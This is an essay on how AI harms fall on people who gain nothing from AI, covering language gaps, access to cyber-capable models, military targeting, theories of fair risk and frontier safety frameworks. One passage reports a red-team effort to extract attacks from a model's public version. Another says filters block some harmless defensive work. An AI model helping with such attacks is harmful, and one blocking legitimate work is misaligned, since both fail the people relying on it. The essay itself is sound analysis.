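A safety score that combines several languages can hide weak protection in one of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a single rate for seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. It reports that 99.53% of responses to harmful requests on its consumer site were harmless. If six languages scored 99.9% and one scored 97.3%, the average would be the same, but speakers of the seventh language would get harmful answers 27 times as often as speakers of the other six. They could not learn this from the published figure.

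Weak safeguards in Hausa are most dangerous to Hausa speakers when the harm falls on the user, as with bad medical advice, or when a fraudster wants to write to victims in Hausa. Other harms cross borders, since a harmful answer in one language can be used against people anywhere. Language is also only a rough guide to country. Many Nigerians use chatbots in English, and a Somali speaker in London may get weaker protection than their English-speaking neighbours.

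Money may matter as much as language. The largest gaps are mostly in small models that are cheap to run, so people who can't afford the leading models may be more exposed. This is an inference, because the studies measured how models behave, not who uses them.

### Who gets the strongest models first

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The companies it named at the launch, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, were American. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reported that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws and Anthropic was letting in more organisations. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that a few Indian organisations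 then gained access. Their names are not public. Because many participants are unnamed, outsiders cannot fully list the countries that were left out. China, Russia and Iran surely were, since Anthropic doesn't offer its products there.

There is a good case for restricting a model like this. Attackers can use a newly found flaw at once, while patching it takes time, so giving everyone the model on the same day would favour attackers. Starting with the makers of widely used software also protects people outside the programme. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Nairobi can install the same patch as a hospital in Boston.

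The complaint about unequal protection is strongest for software that only one country uses. A local contractor may have built a national tax portal or hospital records system, and no company in California has the code or a reason to check it. Suppose attackers get an equally capable model six months after the initial partners do. A partner has six months to find and fix its own flaws. An organisation that joins two months after the initial partners has four, and a tax office that has to wait for general release has no head start.

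The difference had narrowed by September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and kept Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, for vetted users. The public version can look for flaws in source code, which Anthropic considers more useful to defenders because they usually have the code and attackers often don't. It blocks searches for flaws in finished programs because those searches favour attackers. A contractor who wrote a tax portal could therefore use Fable 5.1 to check it. Large customers can also buy a scanning product that runs on Mythos 5.1.

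The limits on the public version, Fable 5.1, seem to work fairly well. One outside team spent about 74 hours trying to get a complete attack out of it and never succeeded with that model alone. But Anthropic accepts that its filters still block some harmless work, which affects defenders without vetted access.

For many organisations, the main obstacles are now probably cost and a lack of skilled staff, not permission. Anthropic could reduce the remaining inequality by giving access to each country's national cyber-response team, which could then scan the government's own software. But some governments would use the same tool to spy on journalists or attack their neighbours, so admitting every country would defeat the purpose of the restriction.

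The evidence that access was unequal is strong. No organisation is publicly known to have suffered a break-in that early access would have prevented, but such a case would be hard to identify because the victim would need to know that the model could have found the flaw and that its own staff would have fixed it in time.

### Early warning about encryption

Countries can also receive warnings at different times. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects passwords, payments and private messages. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, said that the companies had restricted access to the findings and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed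 unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. US officials urged a faster move to newer methods. Other governments may have received private warnings, so the extent of the inequality is unknown.

Secrecy protects people in every country while the old encryption methods are still in use, because banks and phone networks around the world rely on the same few standards. Publishing the details would help attackers immediately, while replacing the encryption in a banking system can take years. A country that hears about the problem a year late may therefore finish replacing its encryption a year late. A general warning to move faster helps, but officials who don't know which systems are weak can't fix the most urgent ones first.

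The US National Security Agency (NSA) has a conflict of interest because it both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones. It once kept a flaw in Windows secret for its own use, until hackers stole and published the tool that exploited it. In May 2017, a malicious program called WannaCry used the flaw to lock computers in about 150 countries and disrupt British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a patch two months before the attack. Earlier disclosure would have given the victims more time to install it, although some might still not have done so.

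The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, keeping other governments uninformed becomes less useful over time and more harmful to their citizens.

### Pressure on a foreign developer

Italy's dispute with OpenAI shows what a country with legal power and a large market can do. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that OpenAI had to stop processing Italian users' data. It said the company had no legal basis for collecting so much personal information to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, and the authority gave it a list of changes to make.

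The service returned on 28 April, four weeks after it stopped. OpenAI had added an age check for Italian users and a form that let people across Europe object to the use of their data for training. In December 2024 the authority fined the company €15 million. OpenAI challenged the fine in court and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned.

Italy had several advantages that a small country without a data protection law lacks. European law allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, so the possible penalty did not depend on how much OpenAI earned in Italy. The authority already had staff who understood the law, and regulators in neighbouring countries were looking at the same problems.

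Almost any government can order internet providers to block a website, as Malaysia and Indonesia showed when they temporarily banned Grok. But a threat to block a product works only if the developer would lose more from the ban than from making the change. Suppose a safety improvement costs $3 million. A country where the developer makes $50 million of profit a year has a good chance of getting it, but a country where it makes $200,000 does not. Sixteen of these smaller markets acting together would put $3.2 million of profit at risk, enough to make the change worthwhile, which is an argument for regional agreements.

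Small countries sometimes benefit from a larger country's efforts. If a developer finds it simpler to run one version of its product everywhere, a change made for Italy also reaches people in Malawi. But developers can limit a change to the place that demanded it, as OpenAI did with its age check.

Blocking a tool does less to protect bystanders. If Indonesia bans an image generator, a user in London can still make a sexual image of a woman in Jakarta, who then needs help from British police or an American company. Going to court at home can be slow even when the court accepts the case, as the Kenyan moderators suing Meta have found.

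The Italian episode is good evidence that a determined regulator can change a product quickly. But it is only one case, and it concerned data protection and children's access, so it does not show how a developer would respond to a demand for an expensive safeguard against fraud or violence.

### Coping with the losses

Poorer countries generally have fewer people using AI. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses it in some countries, but probably less than 10% does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Where fewer people use AI, fewer people in crisis talk to chatbots, so fewer users are harmed. But low use doesn't protect people from a foreign fraudster with a cloned voice or a cyberattack on the local hospital. Bystanders therefore probably make up a larger share of the victims in these countries.

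The same loss also does more damage to a poorer household. A $500 fraud costs a Nairobi data worker earning $238 a month more than two months' pay. A typical full-time worker in the United States earns $500 in about two days.

Legal protection is weaker on average in the poorest countries. 2021 figures from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, show that 71% of all countries had data protection laws, compared with 48% of the least developed ones. Even where these laws exist, they may not be enforced.

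Cyber-defence follows income less closely. The *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024*, from the UN's International Telecommunication Union, puts 46 countries in its top tier, including Rwanda, Tanzania, Kenya and Bangladesh but not Canada or Switzerland. Scores depend mostly on whether governments have the right laws, agencies and training programmes. A country can score well even if its hospitals have no recent backups, so the index is weak evidence of how quickly they would recover from an attack.

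The 2022 cyberattack on Costa Rica shows what recovery can involve, although nobody has linked the attack to AI. Criminals locked computers at the finance ministry and other public bodies, which disrupted tax collection and customs for weeks. The president declared a national emergency, and the United States later gave $25 million towards rebuilding the country's cyber defences. Countries without a rich ally might have to take that money from schools or clinics.

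This comparison supports only the conclusion that poorer countries tend to have fewer users at risk but less help for people who are harmed. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger for AI. Incident records don't settle the question because they come mostly from English-language news and miss many relevant cases.

### The strike on a school in Minab

People can also be exposed when a foreign military uses AI against their country. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes how the US military used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had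 not released its own findings by late November.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

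No one has established that a model's safeguard failed. If the military's records wrongly listed the school as a military building, people could have made the same mistake without AI. The speed of the campaign still raises concern about human oversight, which is itself a safeguard. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds. Many teams could have worked at once, and they may have checked some targets days earlier, so this figure doesn't show how long anyone spent checking the school.

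The children and their families had no say in how another country's military chose its targets, and they could not find out which systems it used. They also have almost no legal remedy. US law bars claims against the government over combat in wartime. Iran cannot fine Palantir or Anthropic, and it cannot threaten to block their products because neither company sells any there.

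## When is it fair to expose people to a risk that brings them no benefit?

It can be fair to expose people to a risk that brings them no benefit, since almost every useful activity endangers someone who gains nothing from it. The four main views on when it is fair are based on total benefit, consent, a fair exchange of risks, and whether each affected person could accept the reasons for the activity. Most versions of these views either require or allow full compensation for victims when money can repair the harm, but they differ much more about deaths.

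To compare them, suppose an AI agent saves each of its 10 million users $20 a year, but its malfunctions destroy the business records of 1,000 people a year who don't use it, costing each of them $100,000. The users gain $200 million a year and the victims lose $100 million, so the net gain is $100 million. Fully compensating the victims would cost each user $10 and leave them $10 ahead. If the malfunctions are equally likely to hit any of 10 million outsiders, each outsider has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing $100,000, an expected loss of $10.

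### Total benefit

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks looked for a way to judge policies without measuring one person's happiness against another's. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, argued roughly as follows:

1. People's own preferences show whether a change makes them better or worse off.
2. There is no agreed way to weigh one person's gain in satisfaction against another's loss.
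3. A change that helps some people and harms nobody is an improvement anyway.
4. If the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, the change and the payments together would be an improvement of this kind.
5. So the change makes the economy more efficient, whether or not anyone makes the payments.

The AI agent passes this test, now called the Kaldor–Hicks test, because users could pay $10 each and still be better off.

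Neither economist claimed that passing the test made it fair to leave the losers unpaid. According to Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Kaldor called payment "a political question". Hicks thought no generally acceptable principle could settle whether to compensate losers, but he regretted that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims" and advised economists to consider each reform together with some compensation. Risk analysts often leave out this advice. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) summarises their dominant rule as accepting a risk whenever its total benefits outweigh the total risks.

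The obvious objection is that victims gain nothing from a payment nobody makes. Hansson adds that the rule ignores how a risk is distributed. In his example, a chemical factory has a gas leak, and the only repairman available has a 90% chance of dying if he goes in. Venting the gas would spare him but expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. The expected deaths are 0.9 if he goes in and 10 if the gas is vented, so under the rule he should go in. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him because it is unfair to him. Refusing would mean about nine more expected deaths, but it is at least not an obvious mistake.

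Defenders of the test can reply that if a society adopts every change that passes, the losers from one change will gain from others, and nearly everyone will end up ahead. This is plausible for small losses, but someone who loses $100,000 would need to gain $20 from each of 5,000 products to make up the loss. The reply also fails if the same people lose every time.

The test can also approve both a policy and its repeal, as the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose Ann has two apples and Ben has one loaf, and a policy would leave Ann with one apple and Ben with two loaves. Both would rather have an apple and a loaf than two of either. Under the policy, Ben could give Ann a loaf, which would make her better off than before and him no worse off, so the policy passes. If the policy were then repealed, Ann could give Ben her second apple, which would make him better off than under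 the policy and her no worse off, so the repeal passes too. Feldman notes that this problem doesn't arise when there is only one good, so it doesn't affect the AI example, which involves only money.

A more practical problem is that the test measures gains and losses in dollars, regardless of the hardship a loss causes. A $238 loss is a month's pay for a Nairobi data worker, but under the test a millionaire's gain of $239 outweighs it.

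### Consent

People who object to being sacrificed for the total often appeal to rights:

1. Everyone has a right that others not harm them.
2. Creating a risk of harm to someone infringes this right.
3. People can waive the right by agreeing to the risk.
4. So it is acceptable to expose people to a risk only if all of them agree.

Almost no activity would meet this condition, and Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". For example, any resident of a town could stop everyone else from driving there, and the drivers could stop that resident from heating a house with coal.

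Unanimous consent to the AI agent is almost impossible. If each of the 10 million outsiders independently has a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, the chance that all of them agree is about 1 in 22,000. Some would also refuse in order to bargain. Since a single veto would block a net gain of $100 million, the last person to sign could demand most of it.

One reply is to require consent only for risks above a certain probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difficulty that the philosopher Robert Nozick saw with this. A moral tradition that forbids stealing even a pin sets no minimum size for harms that are certain, so it has no obvious basis for setting a minimum probability for harms that are not. A limit of 1 in 10,000 might be sensible, but it would need some other justification, such as the benefits of the activity. Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that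 attempts to say which risks rights permit have not got beyond "philosophical sketches".

Another reply appeals to hypothetical rather than actual consent. Imagine that the 20 million users and outsiders had to choose a rule before learning which group they would be in. The economist John Harsanyi thought people in such a position would maximise their expected gain. Allowing the agent gives each person an expected gain of half of $20 minus half of $10, or $5, so they would allow it. The philosopher John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, so they would ban the agent or insist on compensation. Both were discussing the rules of a whole society, but their disagreement shows that the conclusion depends on the imagined people's attitude to risk, which the idea of consent does not settle.

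Actual consent still matters where it is practical to ask for it. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) argue that people with no say over an AI system depend on those who do, and risk being dominated by them. Compensating victims in full removes neither the dependence nor the risk of domination.

### A fair exchange of risks

Drivers endanger each other every day without asking permission, and most people think this is fair because the danger is mutual. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, built a theory of accident law on this idea:

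1. Everyone has a right to roughly the same degree of security from risk.
2. People who impose similar risks on each other remain equally secure, so they must bear their own losses.
3. Someone who imposes a greater or different risk than they face in return takes away more than their share of others' security.
4. So anyone injured by a risk of this kind is entitled to compensation, even if taking the risk was reasonable.

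Two aircraft in the same airspace endanger each other equally, so a pilot has to pay for a collision only if they flew carelessly. A house below poses no danger to a plane, so the pilot has to pay if the plane crashes into it, however carefully they flew. In a 1910 Minnesota case, a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a storm. The court found this sensible but still made the ship's owner pay $500 for the damage to the dock.

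Fletcher explains who deserves compensation but does not settle whether the activity should be allowed, because he accepts that society may need to distribute risks unequally. He also excuses some people from paying, such as a taxi driver who jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman, or someone who could not have known of the danger. An AI developer might use the second excuse for an unforeseeable failure, but hardly for one it had listed as a residual risk before release.

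The 1,000 victims of the AI agent pose no comparable risk to its users, so each is entitled to $100,000. People who use the same AI product can pose very different risks to others. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes creates almost no danger to anyone, while a fraudster who uses it creates a great deal. So a developer would be wrong to argue that the risks have become mutual, as they are on the roads, because so many people now use AI.

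Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no convincing moral reason to make unequal risk the test for who owes compensation. He argues that it matters more who could have avoided the risk and who benefits from it. Suppose a rescue helicopter's downdraught injures an unconscious climber, although the crew did everything right. The climber posed no danger to the crew, so Fletcher's test seems to give him a claim. But the crew took the risk for his sake, and few people would think the crew owed him compensation. Fletcher's defenders could exempt risks taken for the victim's benefit, but then the theory has to compare benefits as well as risks.

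Hansson's theory does compare them. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others and looks for a rule for when other considerations can override it. He improves the rule in five steps.

| Nobody should be exposed to a risk unless... | Problem |
|---|---|
| a greater benefit to anyone outweighs it | One person can suffer for another's gain |
| a greater benefit to that person outweighs it | This would stop nearly all traffic and industry |
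| that condition holds, or several people share the same risk and the person gains from the arrangement | People can exchange only one kind of risk for the same kind |
| it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage | One class could take most of the benefit and leave the danger to another |
| it is part of an *equitable* system of this kind | Hansson's proposal, which he says needs further detail |

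The fourth rule allows exchanges of risk between strangers. Someone may breathe pollution from a nearby factory whose product they never buy, while buying something from a distant factory that pollutes other people's air. If enough people are in both positions, everyone may be better off. Hansson added the word "equitable" because a labourer in dangerous work may be only slightly better off than they would be outside society, while people in safe jobs receive nearly all the benefit.

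The weak point in Hansson's rule is the word "system". If it means modern society as a whole, nearly everyone is better off with it, and a developer could defend almost any risk by citing benefits such as clean water and antibiotics. The rule needs a narrower comparison, between the present system and the same system with this exposure removed or paid for. The fair-share requirement makes this comparison natural. If users could compensate every victim of the AI agent and still be $10 ahead, it is hard to call the system equitable while they keep all $20.

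### Reasons that each person could accept

Contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, asks whether a rule is justifiable to every individual. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, sets out its main premises:

1. An action is wrong if it breaks the rules that no one could reasonably reject.
2. People can object to a rule only for reasons of their own, so nobody can add up the complaints of a group.
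3. It is unreasonable to reject a rule if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

These premises rule out killing one person to spare 10 million others a slight discomfort, because the victim's complaint is far stronger than any other individual's and the 10 million complaints cannot be added together.

Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risks. One camp looks at people's prospects beforehand ("ex ante"), so an outsider's complaint against the AI agent is based on an expected loss of $10. Each user would lose $20 if the agent were banned, which is a stronger complaint, so the agent is acceptable. The other camp looks at outcomes afterwards ("ex post"). Nobody knows who the victims will be, but some people will almost certainly lose $100,000, and their complaint easily outweighs a user's $20. On this view, the agent is acceptable only if the victims receive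 enough compensation.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging a policy by the prospects it gives each person. In his best-known case, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save all of them but leave each with a permanent limp. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Many parents would choose the second vaccine for their own child, although about 1,000 children would die. Someone who compared only the worst outcome a child could suffer under each vaccine would have to choose the first.

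Endörfer's objection concerns compensation. In his example, a farmer called Jeb gains nothing from air travel and loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. Ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one in a million chance of such an injury. An airline could promise $500,000 to anyone it injured, or it could pay everyone at risk 50 cents and give the injured nothing more. Both offers have the same expected value for each person at risk, so the ex ante view gives no reason to prefer the first. Endörfer calls it callous to tell Jeb that the 50 cents is all he is owed.

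The same problem arises with the AI agent. Paying all 10 million outsiders $10 each costs as much as paying 1,000 victims $100,000 each. The ex ante view might not require any payment, because each outsider's expected loss without payment is $10 and paying would cost each user $10, so the two complaints are equal. With 20 million users, the cost per user would fall to $5 and the outsiders could insist on payment. It seems odd that what the victims are owed depends on how many users the product has.

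Ex ante contractualists have several replies, and Endörfer answers each:

- **People have a duty to help Jeb anyway.** If this help is as generous as full compensation, the ex post view would allow air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage of being less restrictive. If it covers only emergency care, Jeb is still left much worse off than he needs to be.
- **People fear being left with nothing, or dislike risk.** They would then prefer the promise of $500,000, but an airline could raise the advance payment until they changed their minds.

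Endörfer mentions an advance payment of $10,000 per person, which would total $100 billion for 10 million people. The expected cost of paying ten injured people in full is $5 million. He says the extra cost could be spread thinly over many people, but even 100 million passengers would have to pay $1,000 each. However, a few dollars per person at risk would probably be enough, so his objection doesn't depend on the $10,000 figure.

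The ex post view has a worse problem with deaths, because no payment can compensate someone who has died. If the AI agent killed outsiders and users had only $20 each at stake, the view would require a ban. The same reasoning seems to forbid ordinary air travel. Endörfer accepts that the view is demanding and suggests that perhaps planes shouldn't fly over people's homes. He allows an exception when the harms on both sides are comparable, so letting ambulances speed is acceptable if they kill one person but save two.

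His limit on the view also needs work. He says a harm is foreseeable if each of *n* people has a 1 in *n* chance of suffering it, and treats this as near-certainty that someone will. But if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one victim is only about 63%. A company could also get around a limit set for each product by splitting one dangerous product into ten, each with a low enough chance of causing a death. Contractualists can avoid this by judging the whole type of activity together.

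Compensation doesn't excuse everything, even on the ex post view. Endörfer imagines someone who loads five of a revolver's six chambers, aims at a stranger's legs, pulls the trigger, and pays for any injury. Even with full payment, this would be wrong because of how it treats the stranger. A tool that undresses women in photographs is open to the same objection, and a compensation fund would not make it fair.

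### When the same people are always at risk

So far, the example has assumed that the victims are random. Now suppose all 1,000 victims each year come from the same 10,000 outsiders, who run clinics with an old booking system that the agent tends to damage. Each owner then has a 1 in 10 chance each year of losing $100,000, an expected annual loss of $10,000. Only about 35% of them would avoid a loss over ten years.

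| Test | Random victims among 10 million | Victims always among the same 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | Acceptable, even without payment | Acceptable, even without payment |
| Everyone's consent | Practically impossible | Possible in principle, if the developer pays each owner enough to agree |
| Fletcher | Victims are entitled to compensation | Victims are entitled to compensation |
| Hansson | Acceptable if outsiders gain from the wider system and get a fair share | Very hard to justify without protection or compensation |
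| Prospects beforehand | Acceptable, possibly without payment | Unacceptable without compensation |
| Outcomes afterwards | Unacceptable without full compensation | Unacceptable without full compensation |

The ex ante verdict changes most, because an owner's complaint is now $10,000 against a user's $20. The total-benefit verdict doesn't change, because that test doesn't depend on who the losers are. The difference matters in practice because some harms from AI are far from random. For example, most of the people in Grok's sexualised images appeared to be women, and some seem to have become targets after criticising the company.

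Whether a risk looks random also depends on how much the developer knows. A developer who investigates the malfunctions might discover the old booking system and learn who is in danger. On the ex ante view, this discovery would make an acceptable product unacceptable even though the number of victims stayed the same, so developers could benefit from not investigating. Ex ante contractualists can answer that the relevant prospects are the ones a diligent developer would have found. This amendment is sensible, but it requires someone to decide how much investigation is enough.

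Philosophers disagree about whether known victims should count for more than merely possible ones. Zameska (2025) argues in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* that they should, because contractualism is about justifying actions to actual people, and a merely possible victim may not correspond to anyone. Tomi Francis objects that the ex ante view takes this preference to an implausible extreme. He also rejects the ex post view because he thinks it gives too little weight to the fact that people are separate individuals.

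### Do outsiders really gain nothing?

People who never use AI products may still benefit from AI. They may pay less for services whose providers use it, or receive a medicine that researchers found sooner with its help. Endörfer admits that dividing people into pure winners and pure losers is a simplification, though he thinks many real cases include both.

Suppose the AI agent lowers prices enough to save each of the 10 million outsiders $12 a year. If victims are random, the saving exceeds each outsider's expected loss of $10, so no outsider has a complaint about their prospects. But a victim is still $99,988 worse off, and on the ex post view must still be paid. If the victims are always clinic owners, the $12 barely offsets each owner's expected loss of $10,000. Diffuse benefits therefore justify small risks spread over many people far better than they justify large risks to a few.

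A benefit should also count only if removing the risk would remove it too. A company that sells an image generator might also supply a model to cancer researchers, but it could block sexual images without slowing their work. Sometimes the benefit and the risk are harder to separate. A filter that stops attackers may also stop defenders from analysing an intrusion, as Hugging Face's staff discovered.

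The benefit also has to reach the people who bear the risk. Someone in Malawi can lose their savings this year to a scammer using a cloned voice, while a new cancer drug may take a decade to arrive and cost more than they can pay. Higher profits in California don't help them unless some of the money reaches them through taxes, lower prices or higher wages.

### Can many small benefits outweigh one severe harm?

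On the total-benefit view, enough small gains can outweigh any harm. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, saving more than 500,000 users $20 each outweighs it. Contractualists say that no number of $20 savings can outweigh a death, because no single user's complaint about forgoing $20 is comparable to the complaint of the person who would die.

Each answer has uncomfortable results. Judging risks by total benefit would let a company knowingly kill a bystander if that saved enough other people the price of a meal. But strictly refusing to add up small gains might forbid delivery vans, which kill some pedestrians and mostly bring other people cheaper parcels. Hansson's system of exchanges gives one reason to allow the vans, since most pedestrians also order parcels, but this reason is weaker for those who never do.

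Partial aggregation is a compromise on which, as Francis describes it, a large number of somewhat less serious harms can outweigh a serious one, but no number of trivial harms can. Critics object that a series of small steps could lead from death to a headache, with many cases of each harm outweighing one case of the slightly worse harm before it. This would seem to imply that enough headaches outweigh a death. Defenders can deny that these comparisons form a chain and say that each harm must be compared directly with the death. They still need to explain how serious a harm must be before it counts.

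Under the compromise, if a medical research model prevents many early deaths, the patients have as much at stake as any bystander, so their number can help justify some risk. The same isn't true of an agent that saves people $20. Even for the research model, this argument doesn't justify a risk the developer could remove without slowing the research, or leaving an injured bystander uncompensated when compensation is affordable.

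## Do release decisions count the people who gain nothing?

Companies' rules for releasing frontier models do count people who never use the models, but mainly when a failure could cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, that would kill users and non-users alike. For smaller harms, none of the four frameworks compared below requires a developer to estimate who would be hurt.

### Four frameworks compared

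In a safety framework, a developer describes which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act.

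| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | EU Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose harm counts? | Everyone's | Everyone's | Everyone's | The public's, including harm to fundamental rights |
| How severe must it be? | Catastrophic, such as "existential threats" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Severe", with no figure | Significant, and able to spread at scale |
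| Are benefits weighed? | Yes, benefits to the world | No separate test | No separate test | No separate test |
| Must the developer consult exposed groups? | No | No | No | No, but the Code lists it as a way to gather evidence |
| Who accepts the remaining risk? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies | The developer, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office |

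OpenAI's bar for severe harm is far higher than the 50 deaths in California's law. An episode like Grok's can humiliate a huge number of women without killing anyone, so it would fall below a bar based on mass casualties or enormous economic damage. The EU Code comes closest to covering such cases. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and the Code's examples include sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. But the developer decides whether such a risk is serious enough to assess in full.

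Outsiders have little say in any of the four. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, must approve some decisions and can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports. The trustees may well care about the public, but the public doesn't choose them. Anthropic requires its outside reviewers to be experts with no financial interest in the company, which makes them more independent, but they don't represent the people at risk.

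### Which benefits count

Of the three companies, only Anthropic commits to explaining whether a model's benefits justify its risks. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its work to date would "pass a societal cost-benefit test". It judged the risk low for each threat it had analysed, then described how it could benefit the world as a leading AI company by promoting uses in healthcare and education, developing safety methods that competitors might copy, and advising governments.

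These are mostly benefits of Anthropic's existence as a company, not of releasing a particular model. The report gives no estimate of how they are divided, or whether they reach the people who bear the risks. It acknowledges that Anthropic may be speeding up competitors with weaker safeguards, and that the overall effect of this is unclear.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion in August. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the candour of Anthropic's report but wrote that the company "cannot be objective about this". He also found it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of its core threats, since they can do a lot of damage without being catastrophic.

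Anthropic has better evidence elsewhere that outsiders benefit. Its Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The office now produces its situation report in under an hour instead of up to a day. Defenders have also used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Many people who will never use Claude could be safer as a result, but neither figure measures how many avoided harm.

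Even so, these benefits don't excuse harm that Anthropic could prevent without losing them, for example by improving its fraud filters.

### What a threshold can hide

A risk threshold is a level of risk above which a developer must not release a model without further measures. Koessler and colleagues suggest a cybercrime threshold under which the chance that criminals use the system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. If a developer chose $500 million and one percentage point, the threshold would treat a single bank's loss of $500 million the same as a loss of $10,000 at each of 50,000 clinics, even though the bank would probably survive and some of the clinics would close.

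In practice, AI developers rarely set risk thresholds, because their estimates of risk are unreliable. They use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. One of Anthropic's asks whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make a chemical or biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds:

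1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Work out how a model could lead to the harm.
3. Find the ability at which the risk would become unacceptable.
4. Set the capability threshold there, and choose safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

Developers learn even less from a capability test about who is exposed. A model's ability to write a working attack on a hospital's software doesn't depend on where the hospital is, but a hospital with good backups might recover in a day and one without them in a month. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that capability thresholds often leave out this kind of context. They also consider the thresholds poorly suited to harms such as violations of fundamental rights, which may not show up in a capability test.

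Thresholds for catastrophes can also miss smaller harms that add up to a large total. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that would kill 7 million people, which is 700 expected deaths a year. Its everyday failures kill 20 people a year. The developer should deal with the pandemic risk first. If new safeguards then cut that risk to one in a million, expected deaths from a pandemic fall to seven a year. Everyday failures now kill almost three times as many, but they still don't trigger any threshold.

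System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, contain more about everyday harm, but they mostly give failure rates, which are a poor guide to who gets hurt. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, 0.47% of responses to harmful requests were not harmless. Those responses could be dangerous advice that hurts the person asking, or help with a fraud that hurts somebody else.

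Developers also have no agreed way to add up different risks. Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time, and that it is unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should rule out a whole model. An older rule from other industries allows one risk to rise if the developer reduces other risks by at least as much. Under this rule, a company could offset more fraud against pensioners by giving its own users better medical advice, which would leave the pensioners worse off even though total harm had not increased.

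### How small additions build up

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it, so a developer has to choose a baseline to measure it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers variously compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model.

Comparing each new model with the previous one can hide a steady rise in risk. If each release increases the risk by 10%, eight releases more than double it (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). A company that releases a model every three months would reach that level in two years, and could truthfully say each time that the new model was only slightly riskier than the last. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

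Comparisons with competitors have a different flaw. Suppose two companies offer equally dangerous models, criminals need only one of them, and the resulting attacks harm 100 people a year. If only one company withdrew its model, the criminals would switch to the other, so each model's marginal risk is zero, even though withdrawing both would prevent all the harm. Each company can therefore use the other to justify its own release without having to account for the 100 victims.

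Anthropic's rules partly address this. If it considers the industry's total risk high but relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total.

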